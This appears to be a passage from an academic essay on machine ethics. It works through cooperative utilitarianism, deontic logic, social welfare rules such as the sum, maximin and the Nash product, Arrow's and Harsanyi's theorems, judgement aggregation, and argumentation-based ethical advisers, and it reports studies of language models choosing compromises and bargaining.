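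Giving everyone the same strategy can lead to a worse result when they ought to do different things. In another of Regan's examples, both pushing is worth 3, exactly one pushing is worth 4, and neither pushing is worth 0. If both must make the same definite choice, they can get no more than 3. If each pushes with a probability of 0.8, the average rises to 3.2, the highest possible with a shared random strategy. A rule that distinguishes between them, such as "the older one pushes", gives 4.

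In team reasoning, which Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden developed, each person asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what the other will do?" Each then finds the best joint action and does their part in it. With the original buttons, the best joint action is for both to push. When exactly one should push, two joint actions are equally good, so the team also needs a way to choose between them.

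The economist John Roemer calls a joint action a Kantian equilibrium if no one would prefer that everyone make the same change. For example, people fishing on a shared lake are in such an equilibrium if none of them would want everyone to fish, say, 10% more or less. Someone who considered changing only their own fishing would usually fish more, because most of the resulting loss would fall on the others.

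Applying this to the buttons requires deciding what counts as the same change. Let pushing be an effort of 1 and not pushing be 0. If everyone can add the same amount of effort, Whiff and Poof can both move from 0 to 1. Each would prefer that, so "neither pushes" is not an equilibrium. But if everyone must multiply their effort by the same factor, zero remains zero, and "neither pushes" is an equilibrium. Roemer uses both kinds of change for different economic problems.

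His method does not require a shared goal because each agent can judge the joint change by its own payoff. Two selfish delivery robots would therefore both go slow, but the resident would benefit only by luck, as with a bargain between the robots.

### When the partner does not push

These methods all succeed if both people use them and each can count on the other to do so. But their results differ when Poof never pushes and Whiff knows it.

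| Method | Both use it | Poof never pushes, and Whiff knows |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 10 or 6 | 6 |
| Best rule for all, no exceptions | 10 | 0 |
| Harsanyi's rule utilitarianism | 10 | 6 |
| Cooperative utilitarianism | 10 | 6 |
| Team reasoning | 10 | 0 if Whiff still treats Poof as a teammate, otherwise 6 |
| Kantian equilibrium, adding effort | 10 | 0 if Whiff still assumes a joint change, otherwise 6 |

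The main objection to the methods that do well in both columns is that they need knowledge agents often lack. Under cooperative utilitarianism, Whiff has to know whether Poof is willing to cooperate, whether Poof knows that Whiff is willing, and so on without an obvious end. If Whiff mistakes Poof for a cooperator and pushes, the result is 0. If two willing people mistake each other for non-cooperators, they get 6, which they might also have got under act utilitarianism.

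Regan answers the worry about endless beliefs by saying that cooperators need only a few correct beliefs, as long as no cooperator has a false belief further up the chain. He also describes a longer procedure in which would-be cooperators check each other's conclusions, drop anyone who has made a mistake, and repeat the check if necessary. He proves that those who complete it correctly will recognise each other.

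This proof answers the charge that the theory is circular, but it is less useful to someone who has to act. Sobel (2010), in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, notes that Regan considers only fully objective theories, in which an agent's obligations do not depend on beliefs that may be wrong. So Regan's guarantee covers only agents whose relevant beliefs are true, however they came by them. Regan himself calls how to arrive at such beliefs a pressing practical question.

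In practice, Regan recommends a shortcut in which an agent estimates who is willing to cooperate and what the others will do, chooses the best plan on that basis, and acts on it. In a large group, the agent needs to know only how many willing people of each kind there are, not their names. Regan compares this to the rules of thumb that act utilitarians already use, since they also have to guess what others will do. The comparison is fair, but he concedes that his theory gives an agent more ways to go wrong.

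He also concedes two harder cases. In one, Poof will cooperate only if Whiff believes Poof won't, so Whiff cannot form a correct belief about what Poof will do. In the other, deciding itself has bad effects. It takes time and effort, and in an extreme case a telepath might set off a bomb on detecting that Whiff is using the method. Regan's definition of an adaptable theory leaves these effects out. The telepath is fanciful, but the time needed to decide matters for a robot that has half a second to choose.

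### What the pair ought to do and what each member ought to do

Logicians can state the gap between group and individual obligations exactly. *Agency and obligation* (Horty, 1996) builds on stit, a logic of action by Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff whose name is short for "sees to it that". Stit represents the future as a branching tree in which each complete path is one possible course of events. An agent's choice rules out some of the paths, and the agent sees to it that something happens if it happens on every path that remains.

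To get from actions to obligations, one gives each path a value and compares the agent's options. An option dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. When the options are few, an agent ought to see to something if every undominated option would guarantee it.

For Whiff, pushing is better if Poof pushes and worse if Poof does not, so neither option dominates the other, and Whiff has no obligation to push or to refrain. Horty's *Group Oughts* (2001) extends this dominance test to groups, whose options are combinations of their members' choices. Since nobody else affects the result, "both push" dominates every other option for the pair. So the pair ought to see to it that both push, although neither member has an individual obligation to push.

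Horty rejects defining what an agent ought to do as whatever the agent does in the best possible course of events. That definition might seem simpler, but in the button case it would require Whiff to push, and so risk getting 0, for the sake of a result that Whiff cannot secure alone.

A review of Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic* describes a result that partly closes the gap. Horty's versions of act and rule utilitarianism sometimes disagree about which acts are right. But he also defines plausible versions under which, if each theory counts some act as right, at least one act is right under both. In the button example, pushing can be that act, because dominance does not forbid it and it is part of the best joint plan. A machine could use such agreement to break ties, but the result would still be 0 if its partner failed to push.

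Deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, has also served as a safety check for robots. In *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that a robot should act only if it can prove the action is permissible in a deontic logic that people have chosen. The logic turns an ethical code into statements from which a program can draw conclusions. They implemented and demonstrated the method.

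Whether such a check helps Whiff and Poof depends on the code. If it contains only the individual obligations that follow from dominance, a robot can prove that pushing and not pushing are both permissible. Both robots may then not push, each with a valid proof that it has done nothing wrong. Adding the rule "do your part in what the group ought to do" would prevent this, but it would also make a robot push when its partner has broken down. The proof would be sound in both cases, so the fault would be in the code that people gave the robots.

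What an agent can know also matters here. One of Whiff's two acts will match whatever Poof does, but Whiff can't knowingly match a choice it can't see. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, rank the actions that an agent can knowingly perform. This lets them separate objective oughts from subjective ones, which are the only kind a robot can act on.

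### What a machine builder has to add

Suppose an engineer builds Whiff and Poof as robots and gives both the goal of maximising the value in the table. The engineer must still decide how each robot recognises a partner, for example by a signed message confirming that the other runs the same program. If two plans are equally good, the robots need a rule for choosing between them, such as "the lower serial number pushes". If they can send messages, the engineer must also define how a promise to push changes what the receiver expects and does.

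They also need a plan for failure, and here it is risky to let each robot work out its own best reply. Suppose each robot breaks down 40% of the time, independently of the other. A broken robot does not push, and the other cannot detect the fault. If both are programmed to push when working, a working robot's partner will push with probability 0.6. Pushing is then worth 6 on average and not pushing only 2.4, so the robot pushes.

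For the pair, however, this is worse than never pushing. There is a 36% chance that both robots work and produce 10, a 16% chance that both are broken and produce 6, and a 48% chance that only one pushes and they produce 0. The average is 4.56, whereas two robots that never pushed would get 6 every time. Pushing is the better program for the pair only if each robot works more than 75% of the time.

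Pushing is now the worse equilibrium, and neither robot can escape it by changing only its own choice. The engineer can avoid it by comparing whole programs for the pair before switching the robots on. If two companies build the robots, they have to make that comparison together. They also have to agree on the numbers in the table, which is harder when a result is good for one party and bad for another.

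## How should gains and losses to different agents be combined?

Whiff and Poof agreed on the value of every result, so neither had to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. But most joint actions are good for some parties and bad for others. A social welfare function scores or ranks outcomes based on the welfare of all affected parties, and two reasonable functions can rank the same outcomes in opposite orders.

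Suppose three joint actions lead to outcomes X, Y and Z. The numbers under each name measure how well off that person would be.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Caro | Sum | Nash product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 90 | 1 |
| Y | 8 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 144 | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | 4 |

### The main rules

Write w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ for the welfare of the n affected parties. The utilitarian rule adds them up:

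W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

It picks X, because 20 is the highest total. It makes no difference to the sum that Caro gets only 1.

Maximin prefers the outcome in which the worst-off party does best:

W = the smallest of w₁, w₂, …, wₙ

Maximin picks Z, where nobody has less than 4. The philosopher John Rawls made the rule famous, although he meant it for the basic institutions of a society and not for every decision. Because maximin counts only the worst off, it ranks (4, 4, 4) and (4, 9, 9) equally. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the lowest number in each outcome, then the second lowest, and so on until there is a difference. It ranks (4, 9, 9) higher because 9 is more than 4 in the second comparison.

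The Nash product multiplies the parties' gains, measured from a fixed starting point:

W = (w₁ − d₁) × (w₂ − d₂) × … × (wₙ − dₙ)

Here d₁ is the first party's starting point, meaning what it would have if the parties reached no agreement, and likewise for the others. The mathematician John Nash derived the formula as a solution to bargaining problems. The table sets every starting point to zero, and Y then scores highest. The rule applies only to outcomes that leave nobody below their starting point. Without that limit, two parties' losses would multiply into a positive number and look like a gain.

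Giving priority to the worse off means counting a unit of welfare for more when it goes to someone who has little:

W = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)

The function f always rises, but it rises more and more slowly. If f is the square root, the scores are 7.16 for X, 7.01 for Y and 6 for Z, so this mild form of priority still picks X. A common family of functions has a dial, α, that sets the strength of the priority:

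f(w) = w^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or log w when α = 1

When α is 0, the rule is the plain sum. When α is 1, it ranks outcomes the same way as the Nash product with starting points of zero, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. As α grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin. In the example, the rule picks X when α is ½, Y when α is 1 and Z when α is 5. So choosing between the rules partly means deciding how much extra weight a badly off person's gain deserves.

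### What happens when one person's scale changes

Nothing so far guarantees that one unit means the same for Caro as for Ana. Suppose Caro's numbers came from a different questionnaire and someone multiplied them all by ten. This would not change Caro's life in any of the outcomes.

| Change to Caro's numbers | Sum picks | Nash product picks | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | Y | Z |
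| Multiply by 10 | Z | Y | X |
| Add 10 | X | X | X |

After the multiplication, the sums are 29 for X, 44 for Y and 48 for Z. Caro's preference for Z over X has grown from 3 units to 30, which is more than Ana and Ben would lose together. Maximin shifts the other way, toward X. Caro now appears to be the best off or equal best off in every outcome, so the lowest numbers are Ben's 9 in X, Ben's 6 in Y, and 4 for both Ana and Ben in Z.

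The Nash products are 900, 1,440 and 640. All three have grown tenfold, so their order is the same. The order depends on the proportion by which each gain changes, which is the same in any units. Going from X to Y cuts Ana's gain by a fifth and Ben's by a third, and triples Caro's. This multiplies the Nash product by 0.8 × 2/3 × 3 = 1.6, so Y is better.

The last row of the table shows the drawback of this. Adding 10 to all of Caro's numbers does not change the sum's ranking, because every total rises by 10. But Caro's gain now goes from 11 in X to 13 in Y, which is proportionally too small an increase to make up for what Ana and Ben lose.

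So the Nash product doesn't need a common unit, but it does need a fixed fallback for each party, which is what that party would have with no agreement. If Caro's fallback is 2.8, the rule excludes X because it would leave Caro worse off. Y scores 8 × 6 × 0.2 = 9.6 and Z scores 4 × 4 × 1.2 = 19.2, so the rule picks Z. A better fallback makes a party harder to satisfy, as it does in real bargaining. This is a moral weakness if the fallback is unjust, since someone who starts with nothing will accept almost any gain.

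Summing gains and losses requires comparing their sizes across agents, so there must be a fact about whether Caro's gain from moving from one outcome to another is larger than Ana's loss. Maximin requires comparing how well off the agents are, to identify who is worst off.

A common shortcut is to rescale everyone's outcomes so that their worst available outcome is 0 and their best is 1. This seemingly neutral method assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone. A person choosing between two flavours of ice cream would then count as much as a person whose life was at stake.

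### Can one do without comparing people?

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that comparing the strength of different people's preferences made no sense, so he asked what one could do with rankings alone. For the outcomes above, Ana and Ben both rank X first, Y second and Z third, and Caro ranks them in reverse. Majority votes between each pair produce the ranking X, Y, Z. Caro's ranking would be the same if X, Y and Z were worth 3.8, 3.9 and 4 to Caro instead of 1, 3 and 4, so the votes cannot reflect how much Caro has to lose.

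Majority voting sometimes gives no ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. Three people rank options A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers another.

Arrow proved that this is not a peculiarity of majority voting. If there are more than two options, no method of combining rankings meets all five of these conditions:

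- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group's ranking.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

The last condition is the most controversial. Suppose each voter gives four points to their first choice, three to the second, two to the third and one to the last. If one voter ranks the options ABCD and two rank them BACD, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the ABCD voter moves B to last place, A wins by 10 to 9, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. The condition rules out this method, which also gives voters a reason to report false rankings.

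Arrow's framework leaves out how strongly each person prefers one option to another and how that strength compares with someone else's. The economist Amartya Sen extended the framework by replacing rankings with numerical utilities, and found that adding preference strength alone does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result. If each person's numbers have their own arbitrary unit and zero, nobody can tell whether Ana's 6-unit loss is bigger than Caro's 3-unit gain. Once the numbers are comparable, both the utilitarian sum and Rawls's rule can be used. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information about welfare the most promising way to avoid Arrow's result.

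The Nash product is consistent with Sen's result, even though it ignores each person's unit. Sen's result assumes that each person's zero is arbitrary too, which rules out the fixed starting point that the Nash product uses.

Another solution is to have everyone grade each option on a shared scale, then rank the options by their median grade. With an odd number of people, this meets Arrow's conditions, suitably restated. The grades need not measure how much better one option is than another, but people do have to use them in the same way, so this method also relies on a kind of comparison between people. If the welfare numbers above are read as grades, X wins with a median of 9, and it would still win with the same median if Caro's grade were minus 1,000 instead of 1. Ignoring how badly one person fares is a serious defect in a rule meant to weigh harms, though it may be acceptable in an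 election.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Even if gains and losses to different agents can be compared, adding them still needs a justification. The early utilitarians gave little. Greaves writes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act but did not justify summation in particular, and that John Stuart Mill did not even clearly say he was summing.

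Harsanyi tried to fill the gap with his aggregation theorem. It concerns lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability, and a fixed population. It has three premises:

1. The ranking of lotteries from better to worse overall obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk.
2. So does the ranking of lotteries from better to worse for each individual.
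3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

When a ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms, one can assign each outcome a number, called its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, so that a lottery ranks higher exactly when its average utility is higher. Harsanyi concluded that one can choose utilities for each individual so that the overall ranking always follows the sum of the individuals' utilities.

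A small example shows why the premises lead to adding utilities. A fair coin toss will give Ana a utility of 4 and Ben 0, or the reverse. The alternative gives each of them 2 for certain. Each person averages 2 under either option, so the options are equally good for each of them and, by the third premise, equally good overall. By the first premise, the value of (2, 2) must then equal the average of the values of (4, 0) and (0, 4). The sum meets this condition because all three totals are 4. The Nash product fails because it gives 4 for the equal outcome and 0 for the other two, and maximin fails because it gives 2 and 0.

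Anyone who favours those rules has to reject a premise. One argument against the third premise is that, if equality matters in itself, the coin toss is worse than the certain outcome because it is sure to leave one person with nothing, even though each person's prospects are the same. The economist Peter Diamond doubted the first premise. Suppose giving a single indivisible good to Ana is exactly as good as giving it to Ben. Expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ana, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

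Harsanyi also based an argument on an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society. In the example, this observer would expect 6.67 from X, 5.67 from Y and 4 from Z, and would choose X. Rawls used a similar thought experiment, in which people don't know who they will be, to argue for maximin. Both approaches are impartial, but they lead to different conclusions because the observers have different attitudes to risk.

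### Does the theorem prove utilitarianism?

Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem does not establish utilitarianism even if all its premises are true. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but the theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which come from a person's ranking of gambles and may not measure well-being at all. Weymark (2005) formalizes the objection in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, arguing that the theory behind these utilities is ordinal, meaning it provides only an order, whereas utilitarianism needs numbers whose differences are meaningful.

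The difference can change which option is best. Suppose the numbers in the X, Y and Z table measure well-being, and all three people are cautious, so that each person's utility is the logarithm of their well-being. Adding the utilities then ranks the options in the same order as multiplying the well-being numbers, and Harsanyi's sum (with equal weights) is highest for Y. A utilitarian who adds up well-being picks X.

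Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning until decision theory supplied one. People could say that one life was better than another, but their use of the word did not settle whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. On this view, Harsanyi gave a vague word a definite sense and proved a result about it. He did not confuse two quantities, and the dispute is about terminology. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) instead add assumptions to the theorem until its conclusion can be read as utilitarian.

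Greaves's reply is strongest against critics who assume that a second, equally precise measure of well-being exists. It is less useful to a designer who already has numbers of another kind, such as minutes saved or survey answers, because the theorem gives no reason to add those up.

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine Caro's scale either. Each person's utilities have an arbitrary zero and unit, and the theorem shows only that some choice of units makes the sum work. For this reason, Weymark (2012), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, uses the term "weighted utilitarian" rules. The theorem is consistent with both the original table, which leads to X, and the version with Caro's numbers multiplied by ten, which leads to Z.

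### The separateness of persons

Rawls raised a more basic objection to adding in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person may sensibly accept an hour of pain at the dentist to avoid a week of toothache, because the same person gets the benefit. Rawls argued that utilitarianism extends this way of choosing from one person to a whole society, and so does not take the distinction between persons seriously. Choosing X over Y gives Ana 2 more and Ben 3 more, and leaves Caro with 2 less. The total rises by 3, but Caro bears the loss and gets none of the gains.

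Utilitarians can reply that they add up welfare because it matters to each separate person, and that weighting each person's units equally is a way of respecting them all. They can also say that the other rules impose uncompensated losses too. Under maximin, which ranks Z above X, Ana loses 6 and Ben loses 5 so that Caro can gain 3. Under the Nash product, which ranks Y above Z, Caro loses 1. Any rule that ranks all three outcomes will leave someone worse off than they might have been, so the complaint cannot simply be that the losers receive nothing in return.

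Part of the objection's appeal may also come from confusing welfare with resources. Taking £100 from a poor person to give £110 to a rich one seems wrong, but a utilitarian would usually oppose it too, because the money does more for the poor person. The numbers in the example already account for this difference, so if they are accurate, Ana and Ben gain more from X than Caro loses.

In a more radical reply, Derek Parfit suggested that if the connections that unite a single life are less deep than people suppose, the boundary between lives may matter less too. Few people would want a machine to rely on such a disputed view of personal identity.

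A critic can answer the first reply by comparing people one at a time and choosing the outcome whose largest individual complaint is smallest. Small complaints then never add up to a large one. This explains why curing one person's agony might matter more than curing any number of mild headaches, which adding up gains and losses cannot explain. But it does not reliably protect the worst off. Caro's complaint against X is 2 and Ben's complaint against Y is 3, so the critic would have to choose X. To reach Y, the critic has to say that a loss counts for more when it falls on someone who has little. This is the idea of priority, and it is compatible with adding across people. The separateness of persons is therefore a good reason to doubt that a higher total always justifies a loss, but it doesn't establish which other rule to use.

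### Which compromise do people prefer?

Philosophers often test these rules against their own intuitions about a few cases. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) asked a larger group of people to judge a systematic set of cases. The paper describes the sum as utilitarian and the Nash product as contractualist, in that it is intended to find a result the parties could agree to.

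The participants imagined advising a local health department. Each scenario had three equally large groups and three proposals. A proposal might shorten the wait for an appointment, cut travel time, lower the cost of a visit or lengthen people's lives, by a stated amount for each group. The participants chose the "best compromise".

The researchers recruited workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Only 646 of 3,239 applicants passed a preliminary test of chart reading. The survey had four versions, each with 102 participants. The first showed only the numbers. The second added a chart in which the option with the largest sum had the largest area. The third instead added a chart in which the option with the largest Nash product had the largest volume. The fourth added both charts.

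In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units. The table gives the results for 18 scenarios in which the rules disagreed and 11 in which they agreed without ties.

| Version | Chose Nash product's proposal | Chose sum's proposal | Chose shared proposal when rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 76% |
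| Numbers only | 54% | 17% | 42% |

Random guessing would give 33% in each column. The Nash product's proposal was far more popular in every version, and its support was highest with the area chart, which the researchers designed to represent the sum. The last column shows how many people chose the proposal that both rules recommended, as a check on whether they understood the task. Only 42% chose it without a chart, so answers based on numbers alone are probably noisy.

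The result is striking, but it supports the Nash product less specifically than it seems to. With three equal groups and benefits of 1, 51 or 101, the two rules can disagree only when the Nash product picks (51, 51, 51) and the sum picks an outcome such as (101, 101, 1). Maximin also picks the equal outcome, and so would anyone who just likes equal shares. Moore and colleagues tested a version of the sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality, and at two moderate settings it made the same choices as the Nash product in every scenario.

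A utilitarian might also choose the equal outcome, because the benefits were amounts of time or money, and the first 50 days off a waiting list may matter more than the next 50. If welfare grows with the square root of the benefit, total welfare is 21.4 in the equal outcome and 21.1 in the unequal one.

Moore and colleagues also ran a second set of scenarios with benefits anywhere from 1 to 101, and people again preferred the Nash product to the sum. They also preferred it to maximin where those two rules disagreed. This makes a simple taste for equality a less likely explanation, but it is still unclear how the benefits relate to welfare. The word "compromise" may also have led people towards an agreement-based rule. In earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and colleagues and by Justin Bruner, which Moore and colleagues cite, people choosing between distributions preferred a higher total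 to helping the worst off.

The researchers put the same questions to five language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. Given only the numbers, GPT-4 chose the Nash product's proposal in 63 of the 72 cases where the rules disagreed and never chose the sum's proposal. But where the rules agreed, it chose the proposal both rules favored in only 16 of 40 cases, little better than chance. With the description of the Nash product, this rose to 26 of 40. Claude 3 Opus behaved similarly, and an older model, davinci-002, performed at chance.

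GPT-4 could usually find the largest sum or product when the researchers asked for it directly, so arithmetic alone does not explain the failures. Moore and colleagues conclude that the models cannot identify when to use the calculation. But the contrast with people is weaker than this suggests, because people who saw only numbers chose the shared proposal 42% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4.

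These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the later work closest to the experiment addresses different questions. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that language models rated utilitarian acts in moral dilemmas as more acceptable after discussing them in pairs or threes than when answering alone. The paper studies moral judgements rather than the division of benefits.

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, play representatives of three groups. One representative proposed a plan, and if any of the three voted no, each group received a fallback payoff. The Nash product requires this kind of starting point. Two of the four possible plans would have benefited all three groups, yet they reached a mutually beneficial agreement in only 6 of 60 games. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain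 from each plan, the number rose to 31. The representatives vetoed every plan under which their own group would have lost points, so the veto protected each group from a loss, but the proposer often failed to offer the better plans available.

### What the designer has to decide

A program can calculate any of these rules in an instant, but someone has to make four choices before it starts.

The designer must decide whose welfare counts. If the model leaves Caro out, X ranks first under the sum, the Nash product and maximin. How the model divides people into parties also matters. Suppose "Caro" is really a household of five, each with the payoffs in Caro's column. If the model counts them separately, Y has the highest sum, at 29 against 24 for X and 28 for Z, and the top option under the Nash product changes to Z.

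Adding up gains and losses also requires choosing a scale and deciding who sets it. If each party reports its own numbers, a party that exaggerates will have more influence over the sum. If the designer sets the numbers, the designer is comparing one party's gains and losses with another's and should be able to defend those comparisons.

Choosing the starting point often amounts to deciding who has what rights. On the delivery street, suppose resident C had a payoff of 6 before there were any robots. Even two slow robots leave C with 5, so if the starting point is the street without robots, C would not accept any joint action without compensation. If the starting point is instead the street with two fast robots, where the payoffs are 2, 2 and 0, switching to two slow robots gives gains of 2, 2 and 5. Slowing down then has the highest Nash product and counts as a favour to C.

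The remaining choice is the rule itself: the sum, maximin or leximin, the Nash product, or some degree of priority. Where the choice is hard to defend, the designer can check whether it affects the answer. With the original payoffs and starting points of zero, the sum, the Nash product and maximin all favour two slow robots, and multiplying C's payoffs by any positive number would not change that. The answer is more sensitive to robot A's scale, because under the sum, "only A fast" becomes best if a unit for A counts for more than 2.5 times a unit for B or C. The people affected can at least argue about whether anything could justify that ratio.

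## What if the agents disagree about what is right?

People may never agree on such a ratio. The rules in the previous section combine welfare, and combining moral verdicts, or judgements that an act is right or wrong, is a separate task. A person's verdict need not match their interests. Ana does best under outcome X but may still think it wrong to choose X because it leaves Caro with so little.

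The difference matters most for people whom others disregard. If Ana and Ben both think that Caro's welfare doesn't count, Caro's loss still counts under the sum and maximin, but it may not affect a vote on verdicts. A designer who works only with welfare still needs moral verdicts, though, because choosing between the sum and maximin is a moral question on which people disagree.

### Three judges and one act

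Verdicts are awkward to combine because they rest on reasons. Suppose three judges all hold that an act is wrong exactly when the harm it does is both serious and avoidable. They vote on each question.

| | Serious? | Avoidable? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in courts with several judges.

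Changing the number of votes needed does not solve the problem. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that, when propositions are connected in this way, no method of combining judgements meets all four of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual judgements.
- It gives every judge the same influence.
- It treats every proposition alike, so that the same pattern of votes always has the same result.
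- The group's judgements are consistent and complete, meaning that the group accepts each proposition or its opposite.

The three judges show why, because "serious", "avoidable" and "not wrong" each get two votes out of three. A method that treats all judges equally and all propositions equally must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction, because a serious and avoidable harm makes the act wrong. Rejecting them is also a contradiction, because the act would be wrong even though the harm was neither serious nor avoidable. The result resembles Arrow's theorem, but it concerns connected yes-or-no judgements instead of rankings.

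Each solution gives up one of the conditions, usually the one that requires treating all propositions alike. The judges find the act wrong if they vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion, but not wrong if they vote only on the conclusion. Voting on the premises gives the group reasons for its verdict but also gives judges a motive to lie. Judge 2, who thinks the act is not wrong, can get that verdict by falsely voting that the harm is not serious.

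The group can also give up completeness by accepting a proposition only if more than two-thirds of its members do. Fewer than a third then reject each accepted proposition, so if the group accepted "serious", "avoidable" and "not wrong", at least one member would have to accept all three, which no consistent person does. However, the group may have no verdict. If 70% of a large group think the harm serious, 70% think it avoidable and only 40% think it both, the group accepts both premises but accepts neither "wrong" nor "not wrong".

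A group that gives some judges more influence can let a doctor decide how serious the harm is and an engineer decide whether anyone could have avoided it. This is sensible if they are experts and agree to divide the questions this way.

The remaining option is to rely on the agents disagreeing only in limited ways. Majority voting gives consistent results if the judges can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. The three judges can't be lined up this way. Discussion may bring a group closer to such a lineup, but a designer can't count on that.

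### Judging another agent by its own values

Before combining verdicts, an agent may need to understand why another agent's verdict differs from its own. *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) presents a model for this. In this model, an agent forms beliefs about its situation and works out which acts are possible and which would satisfy its desires. It uses its values and moral rules to judge which acts are moral. For example, giving to a poor agent supports the value of generosity, and a rule may rate generosity as good. The agent then tests the acts against several ethical principles, ranked by importance, and chooses the act that does best.

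In one example, A is hiding in B's house from C, who wants to kill A. C asks B where A is and threatens to kill B as well. B has moral rules against lying and in favour of preventing murder, and also wants to avoid trouble with C.

| B's act | Follows some moral rule or desire | Breaks no moral rule | Satisfies double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lie | Yes | No | No |
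| Refuse to answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The doctrine of double effect permits some acts with bad effects, as long as the agent neither intends the bad effect nor uses it as a means, and has a serious enough reason to act. B ranks this principle highest and "breaks no moral rule" second. Refusing to answer passes every test, so B refuses. If B had to choose between the other two acts, the ranking would make B tell the killer the truth. Many people would reject that verdict, but they can trace it to B's principles because those are explicit.

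To judge someone else, an agent runs the same process and checks whether it would approve the other's act. Cointe and colleagues programmed a small world in which Robin Hood judges Little John for giving money to Peter. Robin believes that only Paul is poor, so by his standards Little John should have given to Paul, and the program labels Little John unethical. But Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When the program replaces Robin's beliefs with Little John's, the label changes to ethical, because the two disagreed about the facts and not about values.

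The judging agent can also use the other agent's moral rules, its ranking of principles, or everything at once. Using everything tests only whether the other agent follows its own ethics, so an agent with bad ethics would pass if it followed them consistently. The model can therefore show where agents disagree, but it can't settle the disagreement. Cointe and colleagues also noted that the model has no degrees of desire or rightness, so it can't distinguish a slight wrong from a grave one.

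### Settling conflicts by argument

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposes settling such conflicts with an adviser inside the machine that stores the norms of each stakeholder, such as the owner, the manufacturer and the law. When the norms conflict, the adviser uses formal argumentation, a branch of logic that determines which arguments survive the attacks on them.

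In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The home can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. It builds five arguments:

- A, from the parents: telling the parents is enough, so the home should not call the police.
- B, from the law: a minor smoking marijuana is illegal, so the home should call the police.
- C, from the manufacturer: the home should protect its customers' privacy and not call the police.
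- D, from the child: smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal.
- E, from the home's sensors: the smoking is recreational.

A and C conflict with B. D attacks the step in B from smoking to illegality, and E attacks D. A set of arguments is acceptable if its members do not attack each other and the set counter-attacks every argument that attacks it. The largest acceptable sets are {B, E}, which leads to a call to the police, and {A, C, E}, which does not.

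If the smoking had been medical, E would have dropped out and D would have defeated B. A and C would then have been unopposed, and the conflict would have ended without anyone giving up a value. This is an advantage over voting, where the count would have been two stakeholders against one in either case.

Since the smoking was recreational, the adviser needs another way to choose between the two sets. Each argument promotes certain values, and Liao and colleagues rank legality highest, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good service to customers, and health. Under one of their two rules for comparing sets, a set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. Legality outranks every value that A and C promote, so the home calls the police. Under their other rule, the two sets tie.

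Moving privacy above legality would reverse the first result. Liao and colleagues assume that someone supplies the ranking, so when the facts don't settle a conflict, the stakeholders still have to agree on which values matter most.

A later version, described by Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) in *The Jiminy Advisor*, relies less on rankings. The adviser first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments already settle the matter. If not, it merges their norms, so that a single argument can draw on what several stakeholders know. It applies rules about which stakeholder takes priority in the situation at hand only if this also fails. Liao and colleagues reject majority rule and any fixed order that always puts the law above the manufacturer or the user above the regulator.

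Liao and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks. Stakeholders must predict ethically sensitive situations in advance, and the adviser sometimes finds several options equally justified.

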